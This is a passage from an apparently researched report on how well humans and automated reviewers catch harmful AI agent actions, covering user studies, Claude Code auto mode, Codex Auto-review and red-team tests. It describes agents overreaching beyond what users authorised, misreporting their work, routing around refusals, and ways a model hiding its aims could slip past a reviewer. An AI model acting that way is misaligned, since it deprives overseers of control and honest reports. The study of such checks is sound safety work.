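Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which makes the drawbacks of extra information look small. If only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the ledger would stop about 0.3 more harmful actions per 1,000 requests than the short description. But reviewers would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend almost five more hours deciding. In practice, people who rarely see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds. The calculation still suggests reserving such a screen for actions that could do serious damage.

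Reviewers in the experiment saw correct statements, but in a working system the accuracy of those statements depends on the monitor. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It was more reliable when the violation was visible in a single action (95%) than when it arose from several (86%). Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions on its own. This reduced the number of runs with harmful actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model, and from 58 to 7 with another, but each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. If a monitor can settle a case this well, there is little reason to ask a person about it. A person would be more useful for the "unknown" cases, provided the screen explains what information is missing.

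### Errors in work that looks finished

Many errors never produce an approval prompt that looks wrong. The agent does what the user asked but makes a mistake in part of it, which the user has to notice when the agent presents the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people did six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a defect that the check missed. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it and question the agent, and had as much reason to look for defects as most programmers do.

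Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Their confidence didn't predict whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the participant gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence that the solution met all the requirements. Time spent was a better predictor. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But people who find a defect also need time to repair it, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking would have caught more.

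A recent failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, but those 11 tasks came from only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. Practice may have contributed, but feedback on missed errors is easy enough to give that it is worth trying.

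People are even less likely to notice a problem when nobody has suggested that they check for one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With a single general warning at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure, compared with 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious. Only 2.7% could correctly explain what had gone wrong.

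These percentages show only roughly how much the warnings helped. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results table gives group sizes of 183, 60 and 60. If the table is right, the gap between the reminder and the alert is about three people. The study also measured what people remembered noticing, which isn't the same as refusing an action. Still, three quarters of the group that received an alert designed to interrupt them remained unaware of a problem.

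Clearer records of the agent's work don't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with a web-browsing agent. In one case, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

The researchers then built a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A tidy summary can apparently reassure people even when the agent is wrong, which is a risk for the consent ledger too.

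*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents, with 48 people on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct such actions as much once they were visible. This suggests that it may be easier to reduce the number of errors that reach users than to make users better at spotting them.

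### Why the catch rates differ

In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action let about 40% of the overreach through, while Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. In the consent ledger study, the figure was 55% with the simplest screen. The experiments differed in almost every respect, which may explain why people without software backgrounds did so much better than paid testers in a coding study.

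| | Anthropic | Yan, per-action group | Hossain and colleagues, simplest screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unrequested actions approved | 86.4% | 40.3% | 55.0% |
| How common they were | One prompt in a whole session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Participants | Paid testers in a coding study | People outside the software industry | Unpaid volunteers |
| Their role | Working on code with an agent | Supervising a new assistant | Approving or refusing requests |
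| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain-language description | A short description |

The most obvious explanation for why people miss harmful actions is that they are rare. A tester who has approved dozens of harmless commands has learned that approving is nearly always right, and has little reason to read the next one. In Yan's study, the first overreach action came no later than the sixth prompt, so participants soon had evidence that the assistant did things nobody had asked for. But very few people noticed the compromised agent in Li and colleagues' experiment, even though every task involved one. That deception was much harder to see than a plainly worded request to buy a lounge pass, so rarity could still have a large effect in the other studies.

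Whether the type of participant mattered is less clear. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so skill appeared to help when people had to inspect code. In Li and colleagues' experiment, technical professionals noticed problems slightly less often than other users under all three warnings, but the differences are too small to show that expertise does harm. Anthropic's testers might have been experienced and still approved the command because they were thinking about something else.

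The researchers' instructions may therefore have mattered more than the participants' knowledge. Yan asked participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant" and to answer carefully, so their only task was to judge the actions. Before the simulated day, they also answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of these described something the user hadn't asked for, such as reading private messages, which may well have prepared participants to notice overreach. People in the consent ledger study also had nothing to do except approve or refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers were doing coding work that each prompt interrupted.

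The prompts were also worded differently. Anyone can understand "Read your recent bank transactions", whereas a command may need decoding. The consent ledger study gives some idea of how much the display can matter. It varied the screens but kept the share of harmful requests the same, and harmful approvals were 31 points lower with the fullest screen than with the simplest. But even with the simplest screen, reviewers approved far fewer harmful requests than Anthropic's testers did, so poor information probably doesn't fully explain the testers' result.

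The studies also counted different things as a catch. A participant in Yan's study could refuse the lounge pass because she didn't want to spend $25, without noticing that the assistant had exceeded its task. In the per-action group, 30 of the 34 people approved the call to the airport, presumably because they thought it helpful. Without that call, the group's approval of overreach falls from 40% to 32%. Deliberately approving a useful extra isn't the same kind of failure as approving a command that would destroy someone's work. The 60% in Yan's study therefore partly measures preferences, while the 14% in Anthropic's comes closer to measuring whether people recognised danger.

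The existing studies can't separate these explanations because rarity, participants, instructions, wording and type of harm all varied between studies. Only fatigue within a session can be ruled out as the main cause, because Anthropic's testers approved so many dangerous commands early on. To isolate rarity, researchers could use Yan's prompts and instructions but include one overreach action among 50 requests for some participants and 20 for others. To isolate wording, they could show half the participants the raw tool call and half a plain description of the same action.

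## Tests of software that reviews actions in the user's place

Anthropic published its study of 1,053 testers to justify a change in its product. Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. The change makes users safer only if the reviewer lets through fewer harmful actions than the users would. Published miss rates for such reviewers range from under 1% to 81%, apparently depending mostly on which harmful actions the researchers chose.

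### How the default changed

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from the same month, called it "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. By August, Anthropic was comparing the software reviewer with typical users instead of careful ones, and it reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, including a comparison of flagged real sessions. This is compatible with the March assessment, because a reviewer can be worse than a careful person and still be much better than a tired one.

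Anthropic also wanted Claude to work longer without interruption. The company says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but people who chose auto mode early may have been more productive anyway.

In August, Enterprise customers and people who reach Claude through a cloud provider still had to switch auto mode on themselves. According to Anthropic's current manual, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan and provider, unless someone has chosen another default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), revised on 12 November, confirms this but lists unattended runs and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as exceptions that start in Manual mode.

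On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. But Anthropic's published test figures apply only to Claude Code, so they don't show how often the reviewer would let an email assistant write to the wrong person when two contacts share a name.

OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* (March 2026) describes the default settings of Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox without network access, usually confined to the current project, and asks the user when an action has to go beyond those limits. In April, OpenAI added Auto-review, an optional setting that sends these requests to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review already accounted for most use of Codex's desktop app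 inside OpenAI. Most of the agents in Wang and colleagues' survey could ask for approval, but the survey doesn't establish how many did so by default.

### How the reviewer decides

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each tool call in a fixed order. It first applies the user's stored rules, so a deny rule blocks the call and a narrow allow rule lets it run. It then allows read-only calls and edits to files in the project folder, except in a few protected locations. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can inspect the changes later. Most other calls go to the reviewer, including commands, network requests and calls to outside services.

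In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the reviewer. It restores these rules when the user leaves auto mode.

The reviewer is also a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. In the design that Anthropic described in March, it works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags the call, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. The reviewer applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and interfering with other people's work.

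The reviewer also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the code) doesn't authorise a mass deletion. The user can lift some blocks by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. But Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can also add their own prohibitions.

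Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the text that Claude Code sends to the reviewer. This prevents a persuasive explanation from winning approval, as one did from the finance employee in OWASP's example, and prevents text on an attacker's web page from reaching the reviewer directly. A separate program scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them. Removing this text also prevents the reviewer from checking facts. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

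According to *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results. It can also look things up itself. This lets it check more facts but exposes it to more text that an attacker may have written. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a short account of tests by the British AI safety company Apollo Research, lists this trade-off among the main problems for developers of such reviewers.

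When Anthropic's reviewer blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and continues working. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

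### Error rates on ordinary work

In March, Anthropic used 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents to estimate how often actions were wrongly blocked. To measure how often actions were wrongly allowed, it used 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
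| Artificial data leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked calls from about 850 in 10,000 to 40, but roughly triples the share of harmful actions that get through. Anthropic evidently judged that people wouldn't tolerate a reviewer that blocked one in twelve harmless calls.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary users, but also the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also miss more often.

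These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation, which assumed 200 calls a day and 1 harmful call in 1,000. A reviewer that misses 17% of harmful calls would let through 0.034 a day, or about one a month. It would block 0.17 harmful calls a day and about 0.8 harmless ones, so nearly five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A mistaken block does little harm if the agent finds another way. But Claude Code also lists blocked actions so that the user can approve them, and a user who finds that most were harmless could soon start approving them without reading, as people do with ordinary prompts.

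In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

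Trębacz and colleagues give similar figures for Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. On artificial cases of overreach, the reviewer missed 9.7%.

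OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues treat this as a measure of convenience, which is sensible because agreement with users is poor evidence of safety when users approve most of the dangerous commands. Some of the refusals in the remaining 0.9% may have been correct.

### Requests that leave the limits unclear

The highest published miss rate comes from an independent test described in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests in April, when both the agent and its reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The requests covered four routine system administration tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting a faulty service. Nobody was attacking the agent, but the requests were difficult because permitted and forbidden targets looked alike. For example, a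 user might ask the agent to cancel her old job when the queue also contains colleagues' jobs with similar names.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of these unsafe actions run, or 81%. Of these, 51 ran without review because of the exemption for edits in the project folder. The reviewer received the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it received.

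Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests near the limit of what the user had authorised. Their benchmark therefore measures how the reviewer handles hard cases, not how often those cases arise. A Claude model labelled which actions were unsafe, though a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

Still, Anthropic had said that auto mode would handle some of the hard cases. In its March post, it described an agent that is told to "cancel my job", picks the job with the closest name and tries to delete it. Anthropic said the reviewer would block this. In the benchmark's job-cancellation cases, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions, which suggests that the reviewer often fails to apply its rules as Anthropic intended.

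The reviewer was stricter when more was at stake, but not much more accurate. Ji and colleagues ran each type of request in both a low-impact and a high-impact setting. In the high-impact setting, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the share of harmless actions blocked rose from 9% to 35%. Auto mode gave only slight protection on this kind of work. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with it and 38 without any permission checks.

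Auto mode may also make unclear requests riskier because, according to Anthropic's manual, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This avoids interruptions, but a question such as "Do you mean only your own jobs?" would settle exactly what the reviewer is bad at judging. The clarification experiments that Wang and colleagues cite suggest that skipping such questions is counterproductive when requests are vague.

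### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired two outside organisations to test auto mode against attacks. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

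Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the stronger reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If 12% was also the starting rate for that set, the new rate there would be about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%), so the improvement seems to extend to new attacks. But all these rates come from Anthropic, since Apollo's account gives none. Anthropic also warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real use.

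Trajectory Labs, the other organisation, tested prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model, and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of confidential data. The evaluation covered Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, each with the automated reviewer and in a mode without permission checks. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, assuming that the average for Claude covers the same three models.

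| | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with review |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | 0.09% on average (about 2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 2,160) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

The lack of successful attacks with Anthropic's reviewer is only weak evidence that it works. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, and the difference between two successful attacks and none could easily be chance. Codex's arrangement prevented far more attacks, about 95 of the 137 that would otherwise have succeeded. However, Codex's unreviewed mode also has no sandbox, so the sandbox may have prevented some of those attacks.

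In this test, the choice of model affected vulnerability to prompt injection more than whether a reviewer was present. GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer was still far more vulnerable than the Claude models without one. The reviewer in Claude Code may be more useful against overreach, where the agent goes too far while trying to help, without any hostile instruction.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested better protection. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three serious categories and 90.2% across all categories. The results can differ because OpenAI measured the reviewer's verdicts on cases given to it, while Trajectory Labs measured whether the whole attack worked. An attack reaches Codex's reviewer only if it leads the agent to ask for wider access. The two tests also used different agents and scenarios.

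Seventy-two scenarios are also a small sample. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, and counted by scenario, a result with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4% among similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the newer models. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for one attack on auto mode.

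These results apply to particular software versions. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205, but by November the current version was 2.1.322. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the comparison was published. The error rates from March and the benchmark from April predate the current reviewer model. Apollo Research proposes repeating such tests whenever a developer releases a new reviewer or the agents become riskier. That would help, especially if someone other than the developer chose the tests and published the rates.

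### Combining the reviewer with other controls

Both companies warn against relying on the reviewer alone. Anthropic states in its manual that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and it still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could word a harmful request to look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

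OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex agents inside a sandbox, and its network policy requires approval before an agent contacts an unfamiliar address. Its developer documentation advises users who get too many review requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. This follows the same logic as removing unneeded tools before asking a person to approve the rest.

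Users can require human approval for selected actions without leaving auto mode. An "ask" rule in Claude Code forces an approval prompt for a named kind of action, and when an organisation requires approval for a connected service, the request goes directly to the user. A team could let the reviewer handle test runs and downloads but require a person to approve every change to the live database. The prompt would be most useful if it showed which records the change affects, because the reviewer is weakest at judging whether the user meant those records or others with similar names.

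## How people use approval controls at work

Outside experiments, people approve nearly every request an agent makes. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company doesn't describe the users or the period behind either figure. Some people who disliked the prompts may have moved to auto mode in between, which would change the group that still answered them.

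### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic concludes from the 97% approval rate that many users click through prompts by reflex. This may well be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. Suppose again that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who refuses only the harmful requests would approve 99.9%, and one who approves everything without reading would approve 100%. Raising the catch rate from 14% to 90% would lower the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, far too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

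The overall approval rate depends almost entirely on how people respond to harmless requests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers using the simplest screen approved about 92% of legitimate requests, close to Anthropic's March figure, but still refused 45% of the harmful ones. Claude Code users refuse about 30 requests in 1,000. If only one of those 1,000 is harmful, nearly all the refusals must have other reasons, such as an unwanted file or a clumsy approach.

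Better evidence would include how long people take to answer, whether they catch errors planted among the real requests, and whether they catch fewer as a session goes on. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides some of this evidence, including a decline in errors caught over a session, but the company's published usage records show only approvals and refusals.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, and Anthropic takes the contrast with single prompts as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Users must read at least part of a plan to reject so many. Wang and colleagues also found that plans contain more information than most prompts. But a plan gives people more to object to. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step of a 16-step plan, she would reject about 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without paying more attention to each step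 than she pays to a prompt. Users may also reject a plan just because they want to adjust it, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch danger.

### Reviewing agents' code for months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

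Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. They argue that people who had come to trust an agent would approve more of its work but inspect it just as closely. This argument is fairly weak, because someone with good reason to trust an agent might sensibly check its work less closely. Reviewers also have less to comment on when they approve a change, so comments could fall as approvals rose even if attention stayed the same.

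The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, both findings are also compatible with agents writing better code, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly. Their results show that review changes with experience, but not how much of the change is approval fatigue.

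### How users loosen the defaults

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed commands Claude Code uses to run programs. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly all the users who wrote an allow rule made it very broad.

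At some point, 62% of users had bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 62% probably overstates the loss of oversight, because it includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command. The 25% is more serious, because if harmful actions were spread evenly across sessions, a quarter of them would run without a prompt. Even users who caught 90% of the rest would stop only 67.5% of the total. Some of these sessions may have run in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is much safer, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

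Allow rules also affect how to interpret the approval rate. They remove prompts for commands that a user runs all the time, so the remaining prompts should be somewhat less routine. A 97% approval rate for those prompts is more worrying than it would be if people still saw every request.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start, and the comparison can't separate this from the effects of growing trust or fatigue.

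The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people who approve every action can object at the prompt instead of interrupting, which probably explains part of the difference. The reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. The most common was supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption also comes too late for an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

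Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would take one or two irreversible actions a day, few enough for a person to review each one properly. But Claude made these judgements from limited context. Nearly half of the calls were also for software engineering, so the share may be quite different for an assistant that mainly sends email.

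OpenAI has seen similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". They also report that frustrated users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, likewise concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything.

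Public settings files offer some evidence from outside the two companies. UpGuard (2026), a security vendor, collected 18,470 files from GitHub in which users had stored their permissions for Claude Code. Many let the agent download web content and read, write or delete files without asking. UpGuard's press release is titled *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), but the files may not represent developers in general, because people who publish their settings may be less careful than others and one person can publish several files. The files also don't show whether the agent ever used the permissions.

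Users write restrictions too, but often in a form that no software enforces. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public files of standing instructions for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in them matched a built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. A developer can turn a ban on one named command into a deny rule, but can't do the same with "Never commit secrets", because the built-in controls can't inspect a change for passwords. Both rules look the same in the file, and the developer gets no sign of whether the software will enforce them. The search method missed about a third of the eligible rules, so the percentages apply only to the rules it found.

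An allow rule, by contrast, takes effect as soon as the user saves it. A user who adds ten allow rules and ten written prohibitions may therefore think the two sets balance, but the software enforces all ten allow rules and perhaps one of the prohibitions.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval with real sessions in auto mode. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A fully reversible change to a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

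Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either arrangement led to harm overall. For example, suppose each was used for 10,000 sessions, and 10 sessions in each group contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those 10 and 149 others under manual approval, the share would be 10 in 159, or 6.3%. If they flagged the 10 and 407 others in auto mode, it would be 10 in 417, or 2.4%. These shares would match the published percentages even though the two arrangements were equally safe. The bias could also run the other way. To show which arrangement was safer, Anthropic would have to publish the total number of sessions and the number flagged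 in each group.

Users also chose their own mode, and some evidence suggests that they choose manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three satisfied customers, quotes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every call himself when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves auto mode when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more opportunities for serious harm, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

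The grading also adds uncertainty. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades or how many sessions it graded, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. It also doesn't report how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions had appeared in an approval prompt. Some may have run under a broad allow rule, in which case the user never had a chance to refuse them. The comparison therefore measures manual approval as people actually set it up. That is reasonable for choosing a default, but it is weak evidence about manual approval by someone who has no broad rules and reads each request.

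The result points in the same direction as the experiment with paid testers. That experiment was controlled but artificial, and the flagged sessions add evidence from real use, though without controls. Together they make it fairly likely that auto mode is safer than typical manual use of Claude Code, but how much safer is unknown.

About 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May contained a blocked action. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. In March, Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

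### How practitioners say they decide

To learn people's reasons, which usage records don't include, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Half the interviewees worked in Sweden and the rest in four other countries, and 13 of the 18 were at companies with more than 500 employees. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented.

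In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Many look only at part of a request, such as the file name. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast assistant, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People mostly use a few rough tests to decide whether to approve a request: how far the access extends, what could go wrong, whether the action fits the task, and whether the agent is working in an isolated environment. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to approve actions in a controlled environment. For deletion, 69% were less willing to give approval, and 67% were wary of requests that didn't match the task. Sixty-two percent said they would never grant access to sensitive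 data, and 56% said the same of full administrator rights.

These are sensible tests, and if people apply them consistently, a high approval rate is much less alarming. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would put their attention where most of the danger is. However, Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Perhaps people read more carefully when their own files are at risk, or perhaps they overestimate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and didn't observe people at work, so their study doesn't show which explanation is right.

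Some users seem overconfident. In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at greater length, described partial understanding or none. Of the survey respondents, 34% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since people may not notice the change or may not like to report it. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said he would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

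Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. This matters for products that use a person's past decisions to determine which actions to allow. Suppose the user of our email assistant approves 50 replies in a rush before a holiday. A system that learned from her clicks might start sending replies without asking, even though she never meant to allow that. Asking her explicitly about future replies would avoid this, preferably when she isn't in a hurry.

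Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. A person who refuses may object to one command but be happy for the agent to find an alternative, or may object to the whole idea. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for these cases, such as "don't read this password file" and "don't attempt anything that needs my password". With only one button for refusal, the agent has to guess which the user meant, and a log of rejections won't show it.

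They also suggest that approval prompts state whether the user can undo an action and how. Several interviewees already considered this when deciding, but had to work it out for themselves.

### Measuring whether approval is real

A company that relies on human approval needs to know whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes that financial institutions consider this when they classify an agent. In one example, a loan agent collects an applicant's credit record and income, fills in the application and pauses for approval before each entry in the bank's systems. To describe it as an agent whose every material action is approved by a person, the bank would need an approval log showing that reviewers took time, sometimes edited the agent's proposals and sometimes rejected them.

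If the log showed that people were approving steps reflexively, the bank would have to put the agent in the next, more autonomous tier, whatever the software's settings. Agents in that tier handle a whole task and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard. The bank could then no longer count a person's click as a check on every step, and would have to justify the agent's access some other way.

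The draft proposes several indicators but sets no thresholds for them. Each can mislead if a company uses it alone:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | A request may wait for hours while nobody looks at it |
| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever refuse | A reliable agent gives them little to refuse |
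| Edit rate | Whether reviewers read the details closely enough to correct them | Many prompts can't be edited |
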